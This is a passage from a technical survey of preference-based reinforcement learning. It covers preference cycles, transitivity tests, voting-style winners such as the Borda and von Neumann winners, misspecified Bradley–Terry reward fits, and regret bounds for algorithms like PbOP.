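| General preference function | Anything from 0 to 1 |

Under Bradley–Terry, the odds of a over c are the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c, or $7/3 \times 3/2 = 3.5$. Equivalently, the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry score exists if and only if this condition holds. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that the assumption also reduces the unknowns from $n(n-1)/2$ pairwise probabilities to $n-1$ free scores.

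Strong stochastic transitivity requires a ranking of the options but does not assume a curve $\sigma$. As *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) defines it, if a ranks above b, then a is at least as likely as b to beat any third option. This holds for every evaluator whose preference probability rises with the score difference. Data that contradict Bradley–Terry may therefore still fit a score with a differently shaped curve.

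Weak stochastic transitivity only requires that if a beats b and b beats c at least half the time, a also beats c at least half the time. The options then form a ranking, possibly with ties, and any option at the top is a Condorcet winner. But a Condorcet winner can exist without a ranking, for instance when one option beats all the others, which form a cycle among themselves.

People seem to violate strong stochastic transitivity much more often than the weak form. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review by Rieskamp and colleagues, who found a lot of evidence against the strong form and little against the weak one. If the same holds for trajectories, Bradley–Terry will often get the probabilities wrong even though a ranking exists.

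### Where cycles come from

One person's judgements can form a cycle when several criteria matter. Suppose that three delivery routes compare as follows.

| Route | Speed | Smoothness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Best | Middle | Worst |
| b | Middle | Worst | Best |
| c | Worst | Best | Middle |

An evaluator who prefers whichever route is better on more criteria will choose a over b, b over c, and c over a.

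The same table shows how a group's preferences can form a cycle. If each column is a different person's ranking, all three people are consistent, but two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

Disagreement between consistent people can only produce cycles of limited strength. No ranking can place a over b, b over c, and c over a, so each person holds at most two of these three preferences. In any mixture of rankings, the probabilities of the three preferences therefore add up to at most 2. The group in the example reaches this limit, while the evaluator who counts criteria has a total of 3.

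A single person can also behave like such a group if their ranking changes from one moment to the next. For this reason, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, recommend that psychologists stop using weak stochastic transitivity as a model of one person's preferences. They prefer to test whether some mixture of rankings could produce the answers. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* notes that weak stochastic transitivity doesn't imply that such a mixture exists, or the reverse. For up to five options, a mixture is possible exactly when every loop of three options stays within the limit of 2. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* describes such a test, with five items in each category and 15 choices for each pair.

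The existence of a cycle matters more to a designer than its cause, because no single score can reproduce majority votes that form a cycle, even if each person's preferences are consistent. But the best remedy may depend on the cause. Examples include asking about each criterion separately and keeping separate records for each person.

### Testing for a real cycle

One cyclic set of answers proves little, because separate judgements can form a cycle by chance even when a score exists. Counting cycles across a large dataset doesn't solve the problem, because the count doesn't reliably track how far the answers are from a ranking, as Regenwetter and colleagues point out. In a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) similarly object that the study's index of intransitivity isn't based on a model of choice.

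A better test repeats the same comparisons. The designer picks three trajectories and asks about each of the three pairs many times, with other queries in between so that the evaluator doesn't just remember earlier answers. The trajectories must stay fixed, because if the designer reran the policies each time, a cycle could come from the environment's randomness and not from the evaluator.

To show that a particular cycle is real, the designer can run a one-sided binomial test on each pair and require all three to be significant at the 5% level. This needs no correction for multiple tests, because the cycle exists only if all three preferences hold. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.9 for a over b, 0.7 for b over c, and 0.6 for c over a. About 160 comparisons of each pair then give an 80% chance of detecting the cycle, though only the closest pair, c and a, needs nearly that many. If the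 designer chose the three trajectories because earlier answers about them looked cyclic, the tests need new answers.

Failing to find a cycle is not evidence of transitivity, since the sample may simply be too small. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, therefore reverses the test and assumes that transitivity fails until the data show otherwise. For three options compared $n$ times per pair, let $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$ be the observed shares for a over b, b over c, and c over a. The evidence that a share differs from one half is

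$$D(r) = 2n\big[r\ln(2r) + (1-r)\ln(2(1-r))\big].$$

The test sums $D$ separately over the shares above one half and those below, and takes the smaller total as its statistic $T$. If all three shares are on the same side, the answers form a cycle and $T = 0$. For a 5% error rate in large samples, the designer concludes that weak stochastic transitivity holds if $T$ exceeds 4.23. The thresholds for 10% and 1% are 2.95 and 7.29. With more than three options, $T$ is the smallest value over all triples, and the thresholds stay the same.

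For example, if a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c, each in exactly 60% of the answers, $T$ is about $0.04n$ and exceeds 4.23 once each pair has been compared 106 times. If 60% is the true probability, the designer needs about 210 comparisons per pair for an 80% chance of confirming transitivity. In Toyoda's simulations, the error rate stayed close to 5% even in the least favourable case.

*On testing transitivity in online preference learning* (Haddenhorst, Bengs and Hüllermeier, 2021) presents an earlier test that can run while a learner is choosing its duels. Its guarantee requires every preference probability to differ from one half by a known amount. When Toyoda included pairs that were exactly even, the earlier test's error rate rose with the sample size. When the condition held, the earlier test was generally more powerful than Toyoda's for preference margins of 0.05, but Toyoda's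 reached high power sooner for margins of 0.15.

All these tests depend on which pairs the evaluator compares. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, split preference strengths into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic remainder. They prove that their tests cannot detect any misfit if the compared pairs form a tree, meaning that they link the options without closing a loop. The sequential method of Hwang and colleagues, which links $N+1$ segments with $N$ duels, produces such a tree, so its data will always look consistent with a score, whatever the evaluator prefers. When the data do contain loops, the tests can reveal cycles outside the laboratory too. Singh and Davidov found some in National Basketball Association results.

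### Policies can cycle when trajectories do not

Even an evaluator with a perfect ranking of trajectories can produce cycles between policies. Suppose each of three actions leads to one of three outcomes with equal probability, and the evaluator always prefers the outcome with the higher number.

| Action | Possible outcomes | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

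Comparing A with B gives nine equally likely pairs of outcomes. A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, and A's 9 beats all three of B's outcomes, so A wins five of the nine. By the same count, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9.

Xu and colleagues proved in 2020 that such cycles can occur in preference-based reinforcement learning even when the evaluator never makes a mistake. Assumptions about how people compare trajectories therefore cannot guarantee that some policy wins most of its duels against every other policy.

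The meta-reviewer of Xu and colleagues' NeurIPS paper recommended acceptance but questioned this way of judging policies. In the reviewer's view, people compare trajectories to reveal their reward function, so the learner should use their answers to narrow down the reward and then compute each policy's value, rather than treat a duel as a vote for a policy. The cycle would then be an artefact of treating duels as votes.

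This objection is strong when a reward exists, because winning duels and having a high mean score are different goals, as the earlier example of a safe and a risky policy showed. If the best outcome here is worth 12 instead of 9, A has the highest mean but still loses to C in 5/9 of duels. But an evaluator who never makes mistakes gives the same answers whether the best outcome is worth 9 or 12, so the learner cannot tell from those answers alone that A is better. Under Bradley–Terry, the learner can infer the size of the differences from how often the evaluator makes mistakes, and so recover the scores.

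The cycle between policies can remain even when answers are noisy. If the best outcome is worth 12 and the evaluator follows Bradley–Terry, A beats B in 53.6% of duels, B beats C in 53.0%, and C beats A in 51.5%. The reward is well defined and A is the best action, but no action beats both of the others.

Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that, from any state, the policy with the higher mean score wins its duels by a preference margin at least proportional to the difference in means. The policy with the highest mean score is then also the Condorcet winner. The assumption holds if preference probabilities are linear in the score difference, but the example shows that Bradley–Terry answers about trajectories do not guarantee it.

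Under this assumption, the learner can find a good policy one state at a time. Xu and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step. In each state, it compares two actions by taking each one, following the policy already learned for the remaining steps, and asking which trajectory is better. A dueling bandit algorithm decides which actions to compare. If a simulator can start from any state and preferences between policies satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best takes on the order of $H^2|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Without a simulator, a second algorithm uses an artificial reward to reach each state and make the comparisons there.

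### One example, several goals

When no option beats all the others, several definitions of the best one are possible, and they can lead to different choices. For example, a, b and c in the cycle from the test above can now stand for policies. The table gives the probability that the row policy beats the column policy.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| b | 0.1 | – | 0.7 |
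| c | 0.6 | 0.3 | – |

No policy is a Condorcet winner, since each loses to one of the others. The Copeland winner is the policy that beats the most others, but here each beats exactly one, so all three tie.

An option's Borda score is its average probability of winning. It is $(0.9+0.4)/2 = 0.65$ for a, 0.40 for b, and 0.45 for c, so a is the Borda winner. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order if the data contain each pair equally often, because the fitted scores must reproduce each option's total number of wins. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026) confirms that with a strictly increasing curve such as $\sigma$, the fitted scores and their predicted Borda counts have the same order. But the fit predicts that a beats c 63% of the time and that c beats b 53% of the time, while the true figures are 40% and 30%, so it favours the wrong option in two of the three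 pairs.

The von Neumann winner picks a policy at random before each episode, with probabilities $p_a$, $p_b$ and $p_c$ set so that no opponent has an advantage. Against a, playing c gains a margin of 0.1 and playing b loses 0.4, so the mixture breaks even if $p_c = 4p_b$. Against b, playing a gains 0.4 and playing c loses 0.2, so $p_c = 2p_a$. Since the probabilities sum to 1, they are 2/7 for a, 1/7 for b and 4/7 for c, and the mixture wins half its duels against each of the three policies.

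The Borda winner and the von Neumann winner suit different purposes. Against an opponent drawn at random from b and c, policy a, the Borda winner, wins 65% of duels, while the mixture, the von Neumann winner, wins 50%. But an opponent who knows it faces a can play c, and a then wins only 40%, whereas the mixture wins at least 50% against any opponent.

Borda scores also depend on which options are on the list. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021) note in *Preference learning along multiple criteria* that adding copies of an option can change the Borda winner. Suppose the list includes two more copies of c, each of which ties with the original. Policy b beats all three versions of c, so its Borda score rises to 0.55 while a's falls to 0.525, and b becomes the winner although nobody's preferences have changed. The von Neumann winner still gives c and its copies a total probability of 4/7.

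A Condorcet or Copeland winner can be hard to identify when two policies are almost evenly matched, since a tiny change in preferences can reverse which one is preferred. Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues (2021), in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in dueling bandits*, let the learner stop without naming a winner once it is confident that no Condorcet winner exists. A von Neumann winner always exists for a finite list of options, but a list of policies can be exponentially long, so finding the winner requires other methods.

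### What a fitted reward recovers when the model is wrong

Logistic regression returns scores whether or not the evaluator has any. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show what these scores mean. With unlimited data, the Bradley–Terry loss equals

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + Z\,\mathbb{E}_{(i,j)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(i \succ j)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r_i - r_j)\big)\Big],$$

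where $C$ and $Z$ don't depend on the scores. The KL divergence measures how badly the predicted probability fits the true one, and the average counts each pair as often as it appears in the data. The fit is therefore the closest Bradley–Terry model to the true preferences, but "closest" depends on which pairs the evaluator saw.

In the example, changing the pairs is enough to make any of the three policies the winner.

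| Pairs compared | Fitted order | Prediction for the missing pair | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| a–b and b–c | a, b, c | a beats c 95% of the time | 40% |
| b–c and c–a | b, c, a | b beats a 78% of the time | 10% |
| c–a and a–b | c, a, b | c beats b 93% of the time | 30% |
| All three equally | a, c, b | – | – |

With only two pairs, the model fits the data perfectly, so the designer can't detect a problem with the third pair from the fit. Including all three pairs doesn't remove the problem. If the evaluator compares c with a more than three times as often as each of the other pairs, c replaces a as the fitted winner.

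A fitted reward is particularly unreliable when the learner chooses its own queries, because the learner's policies determine which pairs are compared. As those policies change, the fitted reward can change too, even if the evaluator's preferences stay the same. Scores fitted to a balanced set of comparisons have a clear meaning. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) explains that they recover the part of the preferences that score differences can represent, but not the cyclic part.

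Pukdee and colleagues also tested the effect of adding data. They altered a synthetic Bradley–Terry evaluator's preferences so that no score could match them, but left the closest-fitting score unchanged. As data increased, the fitted scores approached that score for both the original and the altered evaluator. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original evaluator and 6.6 for the altered one. More data can therefore make a wrong model's scores very precise while its predictions remain inaccurate.

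The error can reverse a comparison between groups of options. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four answers to a question, two of one kind and two of another. Averaged over pairs with one answer of each kind, the log-odds favour the first kind, but the average fitted reward is higher for the second.

### Rewards with several components

If cycles come from conflicting people or criteria, the designer can still use rewards, but more than one. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two groups of equal size. One values A, B and C at 1, 1/2 and 0, and the other at 0, 1/2 and 1. In the pooled data, every comparison is a tie, so a single fitted reward can't identify B as a compromise. If the designer records who gave each answer, the learner can fit a separate reward for each group and choose B, which gives the worse-off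 group the highest value. The designer then has to decide openly how to combine the groups' interests.

When one person is torn between criteria, forcing a choice may create the cycle. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator also answer that two trajectories are equally good or incomparable. Every pair in the table of delivery routes involves a conflict between criteria, so the answer for all three pairs would be "incomparable" and there would be no cycle.

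The model gives each trajectory one score for each objective. A clear preference becomes more likely as the total difference in scores grows, while "incomparable" becomes more likely as the differences vary more across objectives. If one route scores 3 points higher on speed but 3 points lower on smoothness, the total difference is zero and the spread is large, so "incomparable" is likely. The designer must know the number of objectives in advance.

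Allowing the answer "incomparable" makes fitting harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly for extreme differences has a convex loss. "Incomparable" must be likely when the objectives strongly favour opposite trajectories, whichever objective favours which, but unlikely in between, where the trajectories are equal. Without a convex loss, an optimiser may stop at a poor solution. The model also yields a set of policies for which no alternative is better on every objective, so someone still has to choose among them.

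Bhatia and colleagues instead ask the evaluator to compare options on each criterion separately. The designer specifies a target set of acceptable results. For example, at least 40% of people should prefer the chosen policy for comfort, and at least 40% for speed, whichever policy it is compared with. The Blackwell winner is the randomised policy whose worst result is closest to this set. With a single criterion and a target of 50%, the Blackwell winner is the von Neumann winner.

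Bhatia and colleagues motivate the method with two driving policies, one comfortable and one fast. A majority preferred the comfortable policy overall, but a half-and-half mixture beat both. This can happen when people judge each policy as a whole, but not when they compare single trajectories, because the mixture's win rate is then the average of the two policies' win rates. In their user study on autonomous driving, the Blackwell winner did better than the von Neumann winner in overall comparisons.

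### Whether to keep a single reward

A single reward simplifies everything after the fit, because standard reinforcement learning can optimise it and the best policy need not randomise. The von Neumann winner in the example plays b one time in seven even though people prefer a to b 90% of the time, and a company may find it hard to defend a delivery robot that does this. Evidence of true cycles in human preferences is also thin, and the reward may be repairable. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites Hollender and Kraiczy's result that reweighting the Bradley–Terry loss can make the fitted reward respect the majority's preferences.

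The best-known theoretical argument on the other side is in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025), which shows that a reward can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. The paper also proves that with three or more labelers, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. A Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely, and with three labelers and $n$ responses, its probability falls roughly like $1/\sqrt{n}$.

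The cycles in these results may reflect a small panel of labelers rather than circular preferences in the population. Liu and colleagues describe each labeler as ranking the responses by successive picks, as in the Plackett–Luce model, so the pairwise preferences of an unlimited number of labelers would fit Bradley–Terry exactly. The cycles arise because a few labelers vote on many responses. A designer who wants to serve the population could reasonably treat the cycles as noise.

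The stronger argument for dropping the reward applies even when preferences have no cycles. Suppose policy a beats b and c 60% of the time each, and b beats c 95% of the time. Policy a is the Condorcet winner, but b has the higher Borda score (0.675 against 0.6), so a Bradley–Terry fit on balanced data chooses b. These preferences violate only strong stochastic transitivity, and people's preferences seem to violate it often. Liu and colleagues also see an advantage in randomising. When there is no Condorcet winner, every von Neumann winner mixes several responses, including some that only a minority prefers, whereas maximising a reward usually leads to a single response.

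Whether to keep the fitted reward depends first on what the designer wants. If a true score exists and the designer cares about its mean, losing duels is no reason to reject a policy. If the goal is a policy that people prefer to the alternatives, the designer can test the policy with the highest fitted reward in new duels against its closest rivals. If it wins more than half of its duels against each rival, it is also the von Neumann winner among them, so dropping the reward would not change the choice. If it clearly loses to one of them, as a loses to c in the example, maximizing the reward has led to a policy that a majority would replace with that rival.

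## Exploring with a general preference function

Without a score, the learner has to estimate, for every pair of trajectories, the probability that the evaluator prefers one to the other. Chen and colleagues' algorithm for this, PbOP (Preference-based Optimistic Planning), follows the same outline as LPbRL.

### Fitting preferences without weights

The designer supplies a class $\mathcal{F}$ of possible preference functions. Each function $f$ in the class assigns a probability $f(\tau_1,\tau_2)$ to every pair of trajectories, with $f(\tau_1,\tau_2)+f(\tau_2,\tau_1)=1$. One of them, $f^*$, is the evaluator's true preference function. In round $t$, PbOP fits the earlier answers by least squares,

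$$\hat f_t = \arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{t-1}\big(f(\tau_\ell^1,\tau_\ell^2)-o_\ell\big)^2.$$

Least squares works for answers of 0 or 1 because the expected squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the true probability. If the evaluator prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ in 7 out of 10 duels, and the function class allows any value for this pair, the fitted probability is 0.7.

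PbOP then keeps every function whose squared differences from $\hat f_t$, summed over all past duels, are at most $\beta = 8\log(2TN_{\mathcal{F}}/\delta)$. The covering number $N_{\mathcal{F}}$ is the number of functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within $1/T$. The uncertainty about a pair of trajectories, $b_t(\tau_1,\tau_2)$, is the largest difference between any two remaining functions' predictions for that pair.

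These confidence sets are wide. With $T = 100{,}000$, $N_{\mathcal{F}} = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, $\beta$ is about 177. If the function class does not link different pairs, the learner needs about 18,000 duels between the same two trajectories to estimate their preference probability to within 0.1, whereas an ordinary 95% confidence interval reaches that precision with about 100.

### Learning the transitions without a value function

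LPbRL estimates transitions by counting, which fails if the learner rarely sees the same state twice. PbOP uses regression to fit a model from a class $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition models. The regression target is $V$ at the next state, where $V$ is a function that gives every state a number between 0 and 1. The model predicts the average of this target. For example, if $V$ is 1 when a robot is stuck and 0 otherwise, the model predicts the chance that the robot will be stuck in the next state.

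In ordinary reinforcement learning, $V$ is usually the estimated future reward. PbOP has no reward, so for each state and action it uses the $V$ for which the remaining models' predictions differ most. The size of that difference is the transition bonus, and the bonus of a trajectory, $c_t(\tau)$, is the sum of these bonuses over its steps.

Since the bonus allows for the worst possible target, the error bound holds for all history-dependent policies at once. PbOP's proof therefore doesn't need the count of policies that caused a gap in the proof of Pacchiano and colleagues. (The printed algorithm uses $N_{\mathcal{F}}$ to set the size of the confidence set for transitions too. The regret bound and the version for several trajectories use the covering number of the transition class, $N_{\mathcal{P}}$, which is the one to implement.)

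### Which policies survive, and which pair to run

A policy $\pi$ stays in the candidate set if, for every policy $\pi_0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat f_t(\tau,\tau_0) + b_t(\tau,\tau_0) + c_t(\tau) + c_t(\tau_0)\big] \ge \tfrac12,$$

where $\tau$ comes from running $\pi$ in the estimated environment and $\tau_0$ from running $\pi_0$. Suppose a policy has an estimated 42% chance of beating some rival. It survives while the bonuses add up to 0.09, because its chance could be as high as 51%. Once they fall to 0.06, it drops out.

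PbOP runs the two candidates with the largest expected sum of bonuses. Regret now measures lost duels, with $f^*(\pi,\pi')$ standing for the average win probability of $\pi$ against $\pi'$:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f^*(\pi^*,\pi_t^1)+f^*(\pi^*,\pi_t^2)-1\big).$$

The argument for low regret is the same as for LPbRL, with bonuses in place of distances. While $\pi^*$ is a candidate, a policy that PbOP runs can lose to it by at most twice the expected bonuses for the pair made up of that policy and $\pi^*$. The pair that PbOP runs has expected bonuses at least as large.

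### The Eluder dimension

Uncertainty falls faster when each answer reveals more about other pairs. If $\mathcal{F}$ contains every possible preference function, an answer reveals nothing about any other pair. Even an environment with 5 states, 2 actions and 10 steps has about $5\times10^{19}$ pairs of trajectories, far too many for the learner to ask about one by one.

The Eluder dimension measures this difficulty. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) describes it as the worst-case number of mistakes a learner makes before identifying the unknown function. Formally, it is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which, for every pair, some two functions in the class nearly agree on all earlier pairs but differ noticeably on that one.

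In a linear model, the preference margin is $\langle \psi(\tau_1,\tau_2), \theta\rangle$, where $\psi$ lists $d$ known features of the pair and $\theta$ is unknown. Suppose $d=2$, and the learner knows that the margin is 0.2 for a pair with features $(1,0)$ and $-0.1$ for a pair with features $(0,1)$. A pair with features $(0.5,0.5)$ must then have a margin of 0.05, so it can't surprise the learner. In any sequence of pairs, at most $d$ can have features that aren't linear combinations of the features of earlier pairs. Allowing for small errors raises the Eluder dimension to about $d$ times a logarithm.

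Because the features describe pairs of trajectories, a linear model can represent cyclic preferences. For example, if two numbers describe each trajectory, the single feature of a pair can be $x_1y_2 - x_2y_1$, where $x$ belongs to the first trajectory and $y$ to the second. For a $=(1,0)$, b $=(0,1)$ and c $=(-1,-1)$, this feature equals 1 for a against b, b against c, and c against a. With a weight of 0.2, the evaluator prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, each with probability 0.7.

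This flexibility requires many more features. With 20 features per trajectory and a constant, there are 210 pair features of this kind. Of these, 20 are the ordinary feature differences that a linear score would use, and the other 190 allow for cycles. The regret bound below grows in proportion to the number of pair features, so with 210 features instead of 20, it takes about 110 times as many rounds to reach the same bound on the part of the average regret that comes from preferences.

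### The regret bound and the lower bound

With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to logarithmic factors, PbOP's regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d_{\mathcal{P}}\,H\,T\log(N_{\mathcal{P}}/\delta)} + \sqrt{d_{\mathcal{F}}\,T\log(N_{\mathcal{F}}/\delta)},$$

where $d_{\mathcal{P}}$ and $d_{\mathcal{F}}$ are the Eluder dimensions of the two classes. The numbers of states and actions do not appear. If preferences are linear in $d$ pair features, and the transition probabilities are linear in $d'$ known features, the bound is of order $(d'\sqrt{H}+d)\sqrt{T}$. Transitions have this form, for example, when the environment is an unknown weighted average of $d'$ simulators.

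Schlaginhaufen and colleagues note that a linear preference model keeps the constant $\kappa$ out of such a bound. For a curved link such as $\sigma$, the Eluder dimension is larger by a factor of $r^2$, where $r$ is the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its flattest. For the logistic curve, $r$ is $\kappa/4$ if $\kappa$ is taken over all possible score differences. The preference term is then of order $\kappa d\sqrt{T}$, like LPbRL's.

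Chen and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order $(d'+d)\sqrt{T}$ on some linear problem. The upper bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ in the transition term, and the group suspects that a finer analysis would remove this factor.

The lower bound shows that learning general preferences is at least as hard as learning a linear score, but not that cycles make learning harder. Its proof starts from a problem in which each trajectory $\tau$ passes or fails at random, with an unknown pass probability $g(\tau)$. A simulated evaluator prefers a pass to a fail and flips a coin if the results are equal, so it prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability $(1+g(\tau_1)-g(\tau_2))/2$. These preferences come from the score $g$, so they contain no cycles. The bound therefore leaves open whether general preferences are harder to learn than a linear score for the same $d$.

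### Does PbOP still need a best policy?

PbOP does not assume an underlying reward, but its analysis assumes that some policy $\pi^*$ wins at least half its duels against every other policy. Chen and colleagues describe this as an extension of the dueling-bandit assumption that one option beats all others. Without PbOP's assumption, the proof that $\pi^*$ remains a candidate fails, and regret can be negative.

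If policies have to be deterministic, $\pi^*$ is a Condorcet winner, which may not exist. Suppose the only policies are the three from the earlier example, where a beats b 90% of the time, b beats c 70%, and c beats a 60%. Then low regret isn't a sign of success, whichever policy we choose as $\pi^*$. Measured against a, a learner that always plays c has a regret of $-0.2$ per round, although most people would prefer b to c. Measured against b, a learner that always plays a has an even lower regret, although most people would prefer c to a.

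The algorithm fails too. As the estimates become precise, b drops out because it loses to a, c because it loses to b, and a because it loses to c. The candidate set is then empty, and PbOP has no pair to run.

Wang and colleagues point out that the assumption always holds if $\pi^*$ may randomise, because $\pi^*$ can then be the von Neumann winner. Chen and colleagues define $\Pi$ as the set of all history-dependent policies and do not say whether these may randomise, but their proof works either way. A policy may need memory to carry out a mixture. For example, an equal mixture of "left, left" and "right, right" means choosing the first action at random and then repeating it, which a Markov policy cannot do if the state doesn't record the first action.

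Even then, PbOP's regret bound doesn't guarantee that the policies it plays are close to a von Neumann winner. In the example, the von Neumann winner wins exactly half its duels against each of the three policies, so a learner that plays b in every round has zero regret, although a beats b 90% of the time. PbOP itself would drop b once it had learned that a beats b, because a candidate has to win at least half its duels against every policy.

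### Finding the von Neumann winner through a game

Wang and colleagues use a stricter measure, the duality gap. For a single policy, this is twice the largest preference margin any opponent can achieve against it. A gap of 0.1 means no opponent wins more than 55% of duels. In the example, the gap is 0.8 for b, 0.4 for c, 0.2 for a, and 0 for the von Neumann winner.

They turn the search for this policy into a game between two players, each acting in its own copy of the environment. At the end of the episode, player 1's payoff is the probability that the evaluator prefers its trajectory, and player 2 tries to minimize this payoff. Neither player may see the other's states or actions, because the final policy will have to act without an opponent to watch. If neither player can do better by switching policies, both are playing von Neumann winners.

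The game is easiest to solve when the evaluator judges only the final state, as when someone inspects a kitchen after a robot has cleaned it. Each player can then run an existing algorithm for adversarial decision problems, in which rewards may change arbitrarily between episodes. Player 1's reward is the evaluator's answer, and player 2's is the opposite. To player 1, the reward for a given final state seems to change between episodes because it also depends on the final state player 2 reached.

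The adversarial algorithm guarantees that each player does almost as well as the best fixed Markov policy would have. The average of the policies played then approaches an equilibrium, by a standard result for zero-sum games.

For finite environments, reaching a gap of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $|\mathcal{S}|^2|\mathcal{A}|H^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. With 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 40 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. Large environments with linear structure take on the order of $d^7H^{14}/\varepsilon^7$ rounds, so halving the gap takes 128 times as many. Both cases have computationally efficient algorithms.

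A designer can sometimes bring other preferences into this form by adding a summary of the episode to the state. If the evaluator also cares about the number of sharp stops, up to five, the state can include a counter from 0 to 5. The counter multiplies the number of states by 6 and the bound for finite environments by 36. If a preference depends on the full history, the state would have to include all of it.

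When preferences depend on the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues adapt an algorithm called OMLE (optimistic maximum likelihood estimation). It keeps every model of the environment and the evaluator that explains the data almost as well as the best one, and uses these models to choose what to explore. The true transitions and preferences must belong to classes $\mathcal{P}$ and $\mathcal{M}$ that the designer supplies. Under further conditions on the transitions, which finite environments and many with partly hidden states satisfy, the number of samples is of order

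$$\frac{d_{\mathcal{P}}\,|\Pi_{\exp}|\ln|\mathcal{P}| + d_{\mathcal{M}}\ln|\mathcal{M}|}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $d_{\mathcal{M}}$ is the Eluder dimension of the preference class, $d_{\mathcal{P}}$ is a related measure for transitions, and $|\Pi_{\exp}|$ is the number of policies the algorithm runs to explore in each iteration.

This guarantee covers the number of samples but not the amount of computation. PbOP has the same limitation because it must check every candidate against every history-dependent policy and then search for the most uncertain pair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is inefficient, and Wang and colleagues add that it is inefficient in general even for finite environments.

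In *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) list the complexity of finding an exact solution as unknown for both settings. They show that an exact solution can be found in polynomial time if the evaluator compares single state-action pairs instead of trajectories and the transitions meet a standard condition. That result concerns computation in a known environment, so it doesn't establish how many episodes a learner needs to explore an unknown one.

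### Why the curve matters only when there is a score

Wang and colleagues also cover evaluators who do have a score. Their interface, P2R (Preference-to-Reward), supplies estimated rewards to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. P2R keeps a set of reward functions that fit the evaluator's answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a new trajectory, P2R has the evaluator compare that trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory only if the functions in the set give different values for the difference in score between the two. The same method works for single state-action pairs.

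P2R requires the curve that links score differences to probabilities to be known and to have a slope of at least some $\alpha > 0$. The table compares P2R with the methods for general preferences, leaving out logarithmic factors.

| What the evaluator judges | Goal | Rounds or episodes needed | Efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs with a score, finite environment | Highest total reward | $H^3\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert/\varepsilon^2$, plus $H^2\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ answers | Yes |
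| Final states, finite environment | Von Neumann winner | $\lvert\mathcal{S}\rvert^2\lvert\mathcal{A}\rvert H^3/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes |
| Final states, linear environment | Von Neumann winner | $d^7H^{14}/\varepsilon^7$ | Yes |
| Whole trajectories | Von Neumann winner | $(d_{\mathcal{P}}\lvert\Pi_{\exp}\rvert\ln\lvert\mathcal{P}\rvert + d_{\mathcal{M}}\ln\lvert\mathcal{M}\rvert)/\varepsilon^2$ | Guarantee covers samples only |

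Wang and colleagues give an example of why the curve has to be known. An evaluator prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 with probability 0.7, outcome 2 to outcome 3 with probability 0.8, and outcome 1 to outcome 3 with probability 0.903. The logistic curve fits these probabilities when the outcomes have scores of 0.847, 0 and $-1.386$. Another increasing curve fits them equally well with scores of 0.2, 0 and $-0.3$.

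Suppose action A leads to outcome 1 with probability 0.61 and to outcome 3 otherwise, while action B always leads to outcome 2. B has the higher mean score under the logistic curve, but A has the higher mean score under the other one. No number of comparisons between these outcomes can settle which action is better. (The paper prints the probabilities 0.61 and 0.39 the other way round, in which case both curves favour B and the example fails.)

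A beats B with probability $0.61\times0.7+0.39\times0.2 = 0.505$, so A is the von Neumann winner whichever curve is right. A designer who aims for the von Neumann winner gives up the mean score as a goal, but no longer has to guess how the evaluator's mistakes relate to the strength of their preferences.

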